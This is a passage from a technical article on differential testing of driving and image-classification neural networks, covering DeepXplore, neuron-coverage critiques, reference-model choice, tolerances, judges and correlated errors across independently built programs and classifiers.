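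The totals also don't measure how often the models err. Disagreement gives a lower bound on the models' error rates only for the frames tested, and the program built these frames to cause disagreement. The models may rarely disagree on ordinary recordings even if the search succeeds on 97% of seeds. Many of the differences may also have the same cause, since the test images are video frames. Pei and colleagues warn that the number of difference-inducing images is a poor measure of quality, because anyone can produce more by making tiny changes to one that already works.

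### Using the images to improve a model

Pei and colleagues also retrained networks on the images they had found. The accuracy gains of up to 3% that they report in the paper's summary come from networks that recognize handwritten digits. They took three small networks trained on 60,000 digits, added 100 difference-inducing images to the training data, and trained for five more rounds. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of random images or adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool one particular network.

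The paper proposes labelling each new image with the class that most of the networks chose, so that nobody has to label it by hand. This is reasonable for digits, where the networks were right about 98 to 99% of the time on ordinary images. It is riskier for frames that most models get wrong, because the majority vote would teach the remaining model the same mistake. Three steering models may also give three different angles, leaving no majority. The paper does not report retraining the driving models.

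Another experiment with digits used disagreement to find bad training data. The team relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, then trained one network on the altered labels and another on the correct ones. They generated images that the correctly trained network classified as nines and the other classified as ones, and searched for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. A developer would need a second model, trained on correct steering records, to find faulty records this way.

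### Very similar models

The search becomes slower as the models become more alike. Pei and colleagues measured this by comparing a small digit-recognition network with slightly changed versions of itself. They counted the steps needed to find the first disagreement and averaged the count over 100 seeds. They stopped each search after 1,000 steps.

When the two versions had the same design but 10,000 of their 60,000 training images differed, the search took 257 steps on average. With 100 different images it took 616, and with one it found nothing before the limit. Larger differences in training time also shortened the search, from an average of 454 steps with 5 extra rounds of training to 210 with 40. Changes to the design were much easier to detect. With one extra filter in each of the network's image-processing layers, the search succeeded in about 70 steps, and with four extra filters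 it took 19.

A failed search can't show that two models behave identically, because the program may have run out of steps before finding a disagreement. This matters most for successive versions of one system and for compressed copies, since those pairs are similar by design. The search finds disagreements more easily between separately built models. Pei and colleagues consider it unlikely that independently built networks will all make the same mistake, but the three driving models they tested shared a dataset and a basic design.

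### Does neuron coverage help?

Pei and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage was useful by running the digit search from 2,000 seed images, three times with the coverage term and three times without it.

| Run | Coverage without / with the neuron term | Differences found without / with | "Diversity" without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 871 / 776 | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 789 / 680 | 194.6 / 253.2 |
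| 3 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 734 / 658 | 170.8 / 182.7 |

The neuron term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. It reduced the number of differences by 10 to 14% but increased diversity by 7 to 30%. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade because they wanted varied faults more than many copies of one fault.

But their measure of diversity is the average distance, summed over all pixels, between the generated images and the seed they came from. Two identical images far from the seed would count as more diverse than two different images close to it. Because this experiment allowed only lighting changes, a greater distance mostly means the program made the digits brighter or darker. The table therefore doesn't show that the neuron term uncovered more kinds of error.

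The evidence is stronger that coverage reflects variety in the inputs. In one of the digit networks, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared only 46. A test set with images of many digits will therefore usually have higher coverage than one with images of a single digit, but this doesn't show that raising coverage finds more errors.

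Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 standard test digits together activated only 57.7% of the neurons in the smallest network that Pei and colleagues tested. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) ran the DeepXplore code on the same network design with a threshold of 0, and two generated images activated all the neurons. The program then found many more differences, so full coverage did not mean that testing was complete.

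The driving results raise the same doubt. DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage of the driving models in 10 to 12 seconds from 12 seed images, though those images and their altered copies are too few to test a car thoroughly. Pei and colleagues had excluded the final layers, whose neurons were hard to activate, from the coverage figure.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage correlates with robustness, a network's ability to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the image. They trained 25 classifiers of digits and small photographs, attacked each with three methods for making adversarial images, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks in total. They then related eight coverage measures to two measures of robustness using rank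 correlation, which compares the order in which two measures place the networks. The correlation was limited, and raising coverage did not help to make the networks more robust.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test sets that deliberately raised neuron coverage. Raising coverage made the tests detect fewer defects, made the images look less natural, and skewed the networks' answers more towards particular classes. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared retraining on coverage-guided images with retraining on ordinary adversarial images. A replication of their study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that retraining on tests that raise coverage does not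 produce better models.

These studies don't directly refute Pei and colleagues' reason for using coverage, because robustness is a different goal from variety. They do undermine the more general belief that a test set with higher coverage is better. Researchers have since proposed finer measures, but those are disputed too. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, critically review one that is based on whole layers and the distribution of neuron outputs.

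### Choosing images and judging outputs

In DeepXplore, coverage influences which images the program tries and when it stops, while disagreement determines which of those images it saves as possible errors. If a tester sets λ₂ to zero, the program ignores coverage but saves images by the same rule. The guardrail image would be just as good evidence of an error if it had activated no new neurons.

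*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults earlier work credited to high coverage more likely came from the part of the search that pushes a network towards a wrong answer. In DeepXplore, that part drives the models' outputs apart. The criticism of coverage weakens any claim that the search has been thorough, but it does not affect the individual disagreements found.

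Sekhon and Fleming replaced neuron coverage with a stricter measure but still compared several networks to decide which images exposed an error, which shows that the two jobs can be separated in practice. Their measure uses groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next, and checks whether the tests produced every on-off combination for each pair of neurons within a group. After 550 guided test images, average neuron coverage was 98.5%, but coverage on the stricter measure was only 31%. They were reluctant to compare networks because they had seen that method miss errors and flag correct answers, but neither problem is related to coverage.

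### Choosing a better reference model

When testers use disagreement between models to find errors, the results depend heavily on which models they compare. In *Selecting Test Inputs for DNNs using Differential Testing with Subspecialized Model Instances*, Ma, Yoo and Kim (2021) compared several kinds of reference model on 14,382 unaltered images of handwritten digits and capital letters. The comparison didn't use the images' labels, but the labels let the team count afterwards how many disagreements were real errors.

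The model under test was a small network that misread 1,128 of the images. Two of the reference models used well-known designs, ResNet and LeNet. Others were copies of the small network, trained separately on the same data. The team proposed training two specialists with the same design as the small network, one only on digits and one only on letters, and comparing the small network's output on each image with that of the specialist for the image's category. The results below are averages over ten runs.

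| Reference | Share of the errors found | Share of flagged images that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 44.0% | 62.4% |
| LeNet | 41.7% | 58.2% |
| One further copy | 37.9% | 57.4% |
| Majority of three copies | 26.6% | 71.1% |
| Specialists | 86.4% | 86.1% |

Each of the ordinary references exposed fewer than half of the errors. ResNet gave the same wrong answer as the small network on about 632 images. The two networks were wrong on 7.8% and 7.1% of the images, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 80. Voting made the flags more reliable but found fewer errors, because it flagged an image only when the other two copies agreed on a different answer.

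The specialists did far better, and they did about as well when Ma and colleagues used them to test ResNet and LeNet. But they had an advantage over the other references. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, someone had to tell the system whether each image showed a digit or a letter, and that is part of the label. If the small network classifies a zero as the letter O, the digit specialist will always disagree because it can only output digits. A tester who knows that the image shows a digit could catch that mistake without a reference model. The paper doesn't report how many of the errors were of this kind.

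For driving, a developer might train specialists for night, rain or motorways, and could easily get the category from a clock, a weather service or a map. But knowing that a frame was taken at night doesn't rule out any steering angle the way knowing that an image shows a digit rules out every letter. Driving specialists would have an advantage only if they steered better in their own conditions, and the experiment with characters can't show whether they would.

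### Searching without access to the models

DeepXplore needs gradients, which a tester often can't get. A supplier may keep a model's weights secret, and the software that runs compressed models on small computers usually returns only the final output. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a black-box search, which needs only the models' inputs and outputs.

Their method also works without a seed image. It uses a generator, a network that has learned to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image, and searches for lists whose images make the two models disagree. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of lists, combines and randomly changes the better ones, and repeats. It scores each list on how far apart the two models' outputs are and on how much the image adds to the variety of those already found. Lists that no other list beats on both scores are the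 most likely to survive. The variety score serves the same purpose as Pei and colleagues' neuron coverage, but doesn't require measuring neuron activity.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested eight pairs of image classifiers, each with two models of similar accuracy. Within the same testing budget, their method produced on average four times as many images on which the two models disagreed as DRfuzz, an earlier tool that alters existing images. The images were also more varied, and more of them were valid. None of the models steered a car, so to apply the method to steering, a developer would need a generator for road scenes and a tolerance for differences between steering angles.

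Adversarial images are no substitute for this kind of search. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which the compared models' outputs differed on only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images. An image made to fool one model doesn't help if it also fools the other, or if it fools neither. DeepXplore's objective avoids the first problem by favouring images that leave the other models' answers unchanged.

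The same team also used the images to train a model that predicts which of two classifiers to trust on a given input. The model chose better when trained on these images than when trained on images from DRfuzz. However, training it requires knowing which classifier was right on each image, so this use needs labels.

### Comparing the software that runs the models

A driving system can also go wrong when a sound network runs on faulty software. A deep learning framework is the software library that carries out a network's calculations, and the one used in the car usually differs from the one used for training. *Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of framework for Apollo and Autoware, two open driving systems. For Apollo, it ran each network in PaddlePaddle, the training framework, and in PaddleInference, the one used in the car.

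The tool Scalpel searches for networks instead of images. It takes apart the perception networks that come with the driving systems, replaces some of their operations, and reassembles the parts into new networks that can handle camera images, lidar data or both. The sensor data comes from ordinary driving datasets. The new networks do not have to detect objects well, because the test only checks whether both frameworks compute the same outputs.

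Each test begins in the training framework, and Scalpel discards any network that crashes there. It then runs the remaining networks in the car's framework and looks for three kinds of failure: a crash, an undefined number in the output of only one framework, or a gap of more than 0.1 between corresponding outputs. Zou and colleagues took the 0.1 tolerance from Apollo's and Autoware's code. A network's outputs include object categories and box positions, so the same gap may be serious for one output and trivial for another.

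In six hours on Apollo, Scalpel built 588 networks, of which 512 met the driving system's requirements. It found 16 crashes, and developers have confirmed ten of them. Some came from functions that the car's framework lacks, others from faulty memory management or from settings that were lost in the conversion. Scalpel found another nine crashes on Autoware. Three earlier tools for testing frameworks found at most three crashes each on Apollo, mainly because nearly all the networks they built were unsuitable for a driving system.

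Scalpel also found 21 or 22 cases on Apollo in which the outputs differed or one was undefined. The paper gives both totals, and its list of causes adds up to 22. In ten of these cases the two frameworks implemented an operation differently, and in nine they represented or rounded numbers differently. The other three came from random variation, so they may not be faults. Zou and colleagues counted every network that triggered a difference as a separate bug, so one underlying fault could be counted several times.

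Scalpel's search favours parts and operations that have already led to failures or large gaps. When the search chose these at random instead, six hours of testing produced only five crashes and two other differences. Disagreements, not coverage, guide the search. Zou and colleagues report that their networks used all the available operations, but only as a check on how widely the search had ranged.

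The crashes are the stronger result because a perception network that stops running has failed, whatever the road looks like. The differences in output are harder to trace to a cause, and Zou and colleagues note that developers find them difficult to confirm and repair. The researchers measured differences between numbers inside the perception system but did not test whether any of these would change how a car drives.

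## Disagreements that are not errors

Someone has to inspect the disagreements, and many of them are false alarms. The image may be so distorted that no steering angle is right, or both models' outputs may be acceptable. The reference model may also have made the mistake, which is useful to know but is a false alarm for anyone testing the other model.

### Images that no longer make sense

A tester can limit how DeepXplore changes an image, but those limits don't guarantee that the image stays recognisable. If the program darkens a frame until the road disappears, both networks will still output a steering angle, because a network outputs an angle for any grid of pixels. A difference between those two angles is not evidence of an error in either network.

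Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often test generators produce invalid images for classifiers. They ran five generators and collected images that a classifier got wrong. Each generator supplied 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, and four also supplied 20 photographs of objects. The researchers then asked 220 people to identify what the images showed or mark them as showing nothing relevant. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed. The table compares DeepXplore, which changes pixels, with Sinvad, which uses a generative network to make new images.

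| Images | DeepXplore: recognisable | DeepXplore: of those, same meaning | Sinvad: recognisable | Sinvad: of those, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81% | 92% | 100% | 58% |
| House numbers | 77% | 79% | 90% | 9% |
| Photographs of objects | 90% | 94% | 60% | 83% |

Sinvad's images usually looked like real house numbers, but most no longer showed the original digit. This matters a lot when testing a single classifier, which is how Riccio and Tonella used all five tools, including an adapted DeepXplore. If a 5 has turned into a 6, a classifier that outputs 6 is right, and the reported failure is false. It matters less when comparing two classifiers, because if one outputs 5 and the other 6, they can't both be right. But if the image now shows a 6, a tester who relies on the original label will blame the wrong classifier.

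Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, replaced the human assessors with an automatic check. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images like those in its training set, and rejected any test image to which it gave a low probability. On average, the check rejected 42% of the images that DeepXplore and two other tools generated for eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. Among DeepXplore's handwritten digits, it rejected more than 90% of the images with a covered rectangle but fewer than 1% of those with small patches.

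The team then added the autoencoder's probability to DeepXplore's objective, so the search favoured images resembling the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. The average time to produce one valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

Human judgement casts doubt on the 42% figure, however. Riccio and Tonella ran the same kind of check on the 93 DeepXplore digits on which their assessors agreed. It rejected 65 images that people could read and accepted all 18 that they couldn't, so it matched the assessors on only 10 images. DeepXplore often lightens the original digits' completely black background, which makes an image unusual without making it unreadable. The check did much better on most other tools' images. Across all tools and datasets, the two automatic checks that Riccio and Tonella tried matched human judgement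 78% of the time.

An autoencoder used to filter test images measures how much each image resembles the training data, but testers of driving models often want images unlike that data. If the training data contains no fog, the filter may discard realistic foggy images along with meaningless noise.

Neither study used road images, for which the evidence is much weaker. *DeepTest* adds artificial rain and fog to driving frames, but acknowledges that the results may not be exactly reproducible in reality, because real weather depends on factors such as the sun's position and the size and angle of the raindrops. *DeepRoad* (2018) uses a generative network to turn sunny frames into snowy or rainy ones. To show that these are realistic, it compares them visually with frames from YouTube videos, but it uses no outside assessors and gives no count of failed images.

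### Setting the tolerance

Even on a realistic image, both angles may be acceptable, and the tolerance determines how many of these false alarms reach the tester.

Suppose a tester compares two models on 10,000 frames, and the model under test makes a real mistake on 100 of them. The gap between the models follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 degrees on those 100 frames and 1 degree on the other 9,900.

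| Tolerance | Harmless frames flagged | Errors flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 3,141 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 2 degrees | 450 | 62 | 12% |
| 3 degrees | 27 | 45 | 63% |
| 5 degrees | 0 | 21 | 100% |

With a tolerance of 1 degree, the tester has to inspect 3,221 frames to find 80 errors. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, there are no false alarms, but the comparison misses 79 of the 100 errors. Real gaps won't follow such neat distributions. In a simulator, the tolerance must also allow for random variation between runs.

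*DeepRoad* shows how much the tolerance matters for real steering models. It compares each model's steering angle on an original frame with its angle on a snowy version of that frame. Raising the tolerance from 10 to 40 degrees reduced the number of flagged frames from 4,839 to 653 for a model called Chauffeur, and from 334 to 14 for another called Rwightman.

As the tolerance rose from 10 to 40 degrees, the count for a third model, Autumn, hardly changed in snow and stayed at 5,279 in rain. Every flagged rainy frame therefore had a gap of more than 40 degrees. The model may break down on these artificial images, in which case thousands of flags have a single cause.

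Herbold and Tunkel (2022) studied differential testing of machine learning software outside deep learning and concluded that its potential seemed limited. They still considered it usable by practitioners who know the implementations well, especially if only significant differences in the predicted classes matter. Someone testing steering models could similarly start with frames on which one model steers left and the other right.

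### Speed, bends and duration

The same gap in degrees can be harmless in a car park and dangerous on a motorway. Imagine that two identical cars start from the same point and hold front-wheel angles that differ by δ radians. If their speed is v, the distance between their front and rear axles is L, and the angles are small, then after t seconds they are roughly

y = v²t²δ / (2L)

apart sideways. Take a gap of 1 degree and an axle distance of 2.8 metres. After one second at 5 metres per second, the cars are 8 centimetres apart. At 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, they are 2.8 metres apart, which is most of a lane.

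Duration matters as much as speed, since the distance between the cars grows with the square of each. If the gap lasts only a tenth of a second at motorway speed, the cars are then 3 centimetres apart and their headings differ by about 1 degree, so they will keep separating until one of them corrects its heading.

The significance of a gap between two models' steering angles also depends on how sharp the bend is. A car needs about a third of a degree of steering to follow a motorway bend with a radius of 500 metres. If two models differ by 1 degree there, at least one of them is off by more than the angle the bend requires. Turning at a junction with a radius of 10 metres takes about 16 degrees, and steering 1 degree less widens the radius only to about 10.7 metres. These angles are for the front wheels. The steering wheel typically turns around fifteen times as far, so a tester has to know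 which angle a dataset records.

A tolerance is easier to set in metres along a planned path, as in Waymo's scoring rule. By the formula above, a steady steering difference of about 0.3 degrees reaches that rule's sideways limit in three seconds at 11 metres per second, while at walking pace it takes about 9 degrees. A fixed tolerance of 5 degrees would be far too loose on a main road and too strict in a car park.

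Xu and colleagues' rule also lowers the score gradually beyond the tolerance. A path that exceeds the tolerance by 20% keeps 63% of the points that raters gave the nearest path, and no path scores below 4 out of 10. Testers could similarly rank disagreements higher the further they fall outside the tolerance.

Some evidence weighs against relying too heavily on these adjustments. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) used 45 steering models in CARLA, a driving simulator, to test which measures of steering error on recorded data best predicted how many trips a model would complete. The average absolute error had a correlation of 0.61 with the completion rate, ignoring the sign. Weighting each error by speed, or adding up errors over successive frames, didn't improve the correlation. Checking only whether the model steered left, right or straight gave 0.65, and counting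 errors larger than a set fraction of the correct angle gave 0.64.

Speed may have mattered little because the recorded driver, itself a program, kept to 35 kilometres per hour on straight roads and slowed down only for turns. The experiment also ranked whole models, whereas a differential tester ranks individual frames. But one of its examples suggests that persistence filters, which ignore brief disagreements, can miss dangerous errors. DiffTest4AV, a tool for comparing driving systems, has such a filter. In the example, two models had similar average errors, but one made a short, large steering error in a turn, which can cause a crash.

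### Deciding which model is wrong

Once a disagreement looks serious, the tester still has to find out which model caused it. The easiest way is to run more models and take a vote on their answers. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes the usual rule for classifiers, under which an answer is accepted if more than half of the models give it, and otherwise there is no decision. The paper notes that this rule gives accurate and inaccurate models equal weight.

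An accurate model can therefore lose the vote when it is right. Suppose one model makes the right braking decision on 99% of frames and two others on 80% each, and their errors are independent. The two weaker models outvote the strong one in two situations:

- The strong model is right and both others are wrong, on 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.96% of frames.
- The strong model is wrong and both others are right, on 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64% of frames.

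The outvoted model is right in 86% of these cases. Giving its vote more weight would solve the problem, but the tester needs labelled frames to find out which model to favour.

Adding voters doesn't help on frames that most models get wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when a language model answers repeatedly and the most popular answer wins, a wrong answer can win without a majority. If the model gives the right answer with probability 40% and one particular wrong answer with probability 45%, the chance that the right answer gets more votes approaches zero as the number of votes grows. The same mathematics applies to driving models drawn at random from a population. At roadworks, for example, most models might follow the old lane markings and outvote the few that follow the temporary ones.

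Steering angles rarely match exactly, so a tester might use the median instead of a majority vote. Like the average, the median can fail when there are two ways round an obstacle. If three models approach the crate in the earlier example and steer 6 degrees left, 1 degree left and 6 degrees right, the median is 1 degree left, which is the only one of the three angles that would make the car hit the crate.

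Another option is to trust a stronger reference, such as a network too large to run in the car or one with additional sensors. If the model under test makes the wrong braking decision on 5% of frames and the reference independently does so on 1%, the model under test is wrong in 84% of their disagreements. If developers reduce its error rate to 0.5%, it is wrong in only 33%. A reference that was good enough to test an early version may therefore become the main source of false alarms as the model improves. The reference may also be stronger on average but weaker in particular conditions, as a lidar model might be in heavy spray.

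### Trusting the recorded driver or a human judge

For unaltered recordings, the tester can side with the model closer to what the human driver did. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far to trust the driver. The researchers selected scenes in which the human driver lost points on a standard rule-based score for straying from the lane or making slow progress, and paired the human's path with an alternative. One of them then chose the better path in each of 1,166 test pairs.

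The researcher preferred the human's path in 91.7% of pairs where the choice was between keeping to the lane and making progress, but in 60.4% of pairs where the paths differed only in progress. Always trusting the recorded driver would therefore have been wrong in about two fifths of the scenes where the driver was unusually slow.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether human driving was reasonable in 10,732 recorded segments, then divided the segments into 33,577 two-second windows. By the annotators' answers, 15.3% of the windows were driving failures. Again the researchers had selected driving with low rule-based scores, so neither study shows how often human drivers err in ordinary traffic. The results also show that the rules are a poor measure of whether driving is reasonable, since people considered most of the low-scoring driving reasonable.

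The most direct method is to have a person decide each case, but people also disagree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors agreed on whether an image was valid for at least 93% of the handwritten digits from each tool, but for only 68 to 76% of the house numbers. *DriveCritic* used one annotator, who dropped pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, and did not measure whether a second person would make the same choices. People could disagree even more about driving, because some prefer a more cautious style.

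### Using a vision-language model as judge

Researchers have recently tried replacing the human judge with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. On the test pairs from *DriveCritic*, OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-5 and o3 chose the same path as the annotator 55.2% and 53.3% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Song and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on similar pairs, and it reached 76.0%.

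However, always choosing the human's path would have matched the annotator on 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. The trained judge is more useful when neither path is the human's, as in most disagreements between two driving models, but the experiment didn't test such pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the paths, the judge gave a consistent verdict in only 81.8% of cases.

In *DriveJudge*, a vision-language model uses camera images and a map of the scene to select which of seven driving rules apply. Ordinary software then calculates how well the path follows each rule, and the final score is a weighted average over the rules that apply. If a car has to cross a lane line to pass roadworks, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule, while the software still measures the distance to other vehicles.

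Sun and colleagues tested how often a judge scores reasonable driving above a failure. GPT-5.4 did so 48.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 did so 56.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. The larger version of *DriveJudge* reached 78.9%. In a separate test, the smaller version reached 68.7% when trained to give scores directly and 78.0% when it selected rules. *DriveJudge* needs accurate object positions and lane maps, which a tester with only camera frames won't have.

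Newer general-purpose models may well do better than those tested in these two studies. But a judge's plausible explanation doesn't prove that it based its verdict on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open vision-language models and found that they made confident driving decisions even without an image and reacted too little to changes in the weather.

*VLTest* (2026), a method for testing vision-language models on tasks other than driving, has a judge decide whether a generated input is valid and still has the original answer before it sees the tested model's output. The judge then checks that output in a separate step. It may abstain at either step, and an abstention never counts as a confirmed failure. Driving tests could adopt this safeguard by having the judge decide which manoeuvres a scene allows before it sees what either model did.

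### What a labelling budget buys

False alarms take up labelling time, but inspecting disagreements can still reveal far more errors than inspecting the same number of random frames. Suppose a developer has 100,000 unlabelled frames and can have a person judge only 500 of them. Assume that the model under test errs on 1% of the frames (1,000) and disagrees with the reference model on 2% (2,000), and that it is wrong in 30% of those disagreements.

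- Inspecting 500 random frames finds 500 × 0.01 = 5 errors on average.
- Inspecting 500 random disagreements finds 500 × 0.30 = 150 errors.

The advantage is the share of disagreements that are errors divided by the overall error rate, here 0.30/0.01 = 30. It depends heavily on the tolerance. With the 1-degree tolerance in the earlier table, only 2.5% of disagreements were errors, so inspecting them would find 2.5 times as many errors as inspecting the same number of random frames. Disagreements may also take longer to judge because they tend to come from difficult scenes. If each takes three times as long as a random frame, the advantage falls from thirtyfold to tenfold.

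The 150 errors come from fewer than 150 faults. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) note that many inputs fail for the same reason, so they group similar failures and count each group as one fault. In video recorded at ten frames per second, a three-second mistake produces 30 wrong frames, so five such mistakes would account for all 150 errors.

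Eventually, a person will also have inspected every disagreement. The 2,000 flagged frames contain 600 errors, and the other 400 are spread over the 98,000 unflagged frames. Only about one in 245 of those frames contains an error, so another 500 inspections there would find about two. Inspecting a random sample of all the frames is still useful because it gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, including errors that both models make. If a person finds 5 errors in 500 random frames, the true rate is probably between about 0.3% and 2.3%.

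## Errors on which the models agree

Pei and colleagues accept that DeepXplore cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share, but they do not consider this a significant problem in practice because they think independently built networks will seldom all make the same mistake. They give no measurement to support this view.

DeepXplore's search could not have tested the claim either. It starts from pictures on which the models agree, without checking whether their answer is right. If all three models are wrong at the start, the search may change one model's answer to the right one, and a tester who trusts the majority will then conclude that this model is wrong.

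### An experiment with 27 programs

Three decades earlier, software engineers had faced the same question about the voting systems that Eckhardt and Lee analysed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The answer also mattered for testing, because some engineers recommended writing a program twice, running both versions on large numbers of inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. Researchers had done this in two earlier experiments, so they might not have noticed a mistake that the versions shared.

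Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple missile-defence system. The program had to use radar readings to produce 241 true-or-false results, including whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Before the experiment began, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have led the students to remove the same faults from all the programs.

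The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

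| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some of this would happen by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

Let P₁ be the probability that exactly one program fails, which follows from the same numbers. The probability that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With n inputs and K observed joint failures, the test statistic is

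z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

which gives the gap between observation and prediction in standard deviations. Any value above 2.33 would have let Knight and Leveson reject independence with 99% confidence. They got 100.51. Independence predicts about 126 inputs with joint failures, a tenth of the actual number, and less than one input in the million on which three or more programs fail. There were 704 of those.

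The result is less discouraging for a tester who only wants to find errors, because comparing two programs would have exposed most failures. By the paper's failure counts, an average pair of programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts. But failures were so rare that a second program picked at random would have been right on about 98% of the inputs where the first one failed.

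Some pairs of programs were far worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Comparing the two would have revealed the Virginia program's failures only on inputs where their wrong outputs differed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. When the researchers asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

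A shared misconception doesn't always lead to joint failures, though. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. Their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times.

### Criticism and reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of multi-version programming, attacked the experiment together with three former students. They argued that the problem was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the student programmers had followed no proper development standards. They also had a competing result from a UCLA project with six programs, where testing before acceptance had removed 82 faults, of which only one pair was identical.

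In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only to screen programs for the experiment. As for scale, the UCLA project's 64-page specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms, which gave the programmers less freedom to write different programs.

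Their most important point for differential testing is that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence. Seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of two programs, often caused failures on the same input. The UCLA project had not tested for such shared failures, but a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, did. It used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

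Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one problem their students programmed. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue more broadly that no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Neural networks share many more of their errors than those programs did. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

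The classifiers were wrong on 24.4% of the images on average. Given the similarity of 0.85, an average pair was wrong together on about 17% of the images, and each was wrong alone on about 7.5%. A second classifier was therefore right on only about three in ten of the images that the first got wrong. Comparing the two classifiers' outputs can expose more errors than that, because two wrong classifiers may predict different classes. In an image-classification test of Arguing Machines, a system that compares two networks, disagreement exposed 57.6% of errors.

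All 66 classifiers were wrong on 4.7% of the images. If their errors were independent, this would almost never happen. Some of those images may be mislabelled, but on the others, a tester could not have got the right answer from any of the 66.

High accuracy didn't make the errors more independent. Mania and colleagues also compared 20 networks designed by automated search, all trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their accuracy averaged 96.8% and their similarity 97.5%. On average, each network in a pair was therefore wrong on 3.2% of the images and wrong alone on 1.25%, so the other network was right on about 39% of its errors. If the errors had been independent, that share would have been about 97%.

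A less accurate reference model adds even less. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) used the same 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on ImageNet, the more accurate a model is, the less often weaker models are right where it is wrong. For two classifiers with accuracies of 70% and 80% and a similarity of 0.85, the weaker one is right and the stronger one wrong on 2.5% of all images, which is an eighth of the stronger model's errors.

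Similarity rises with accuracy even when errors are independent, because two good models are usually both right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

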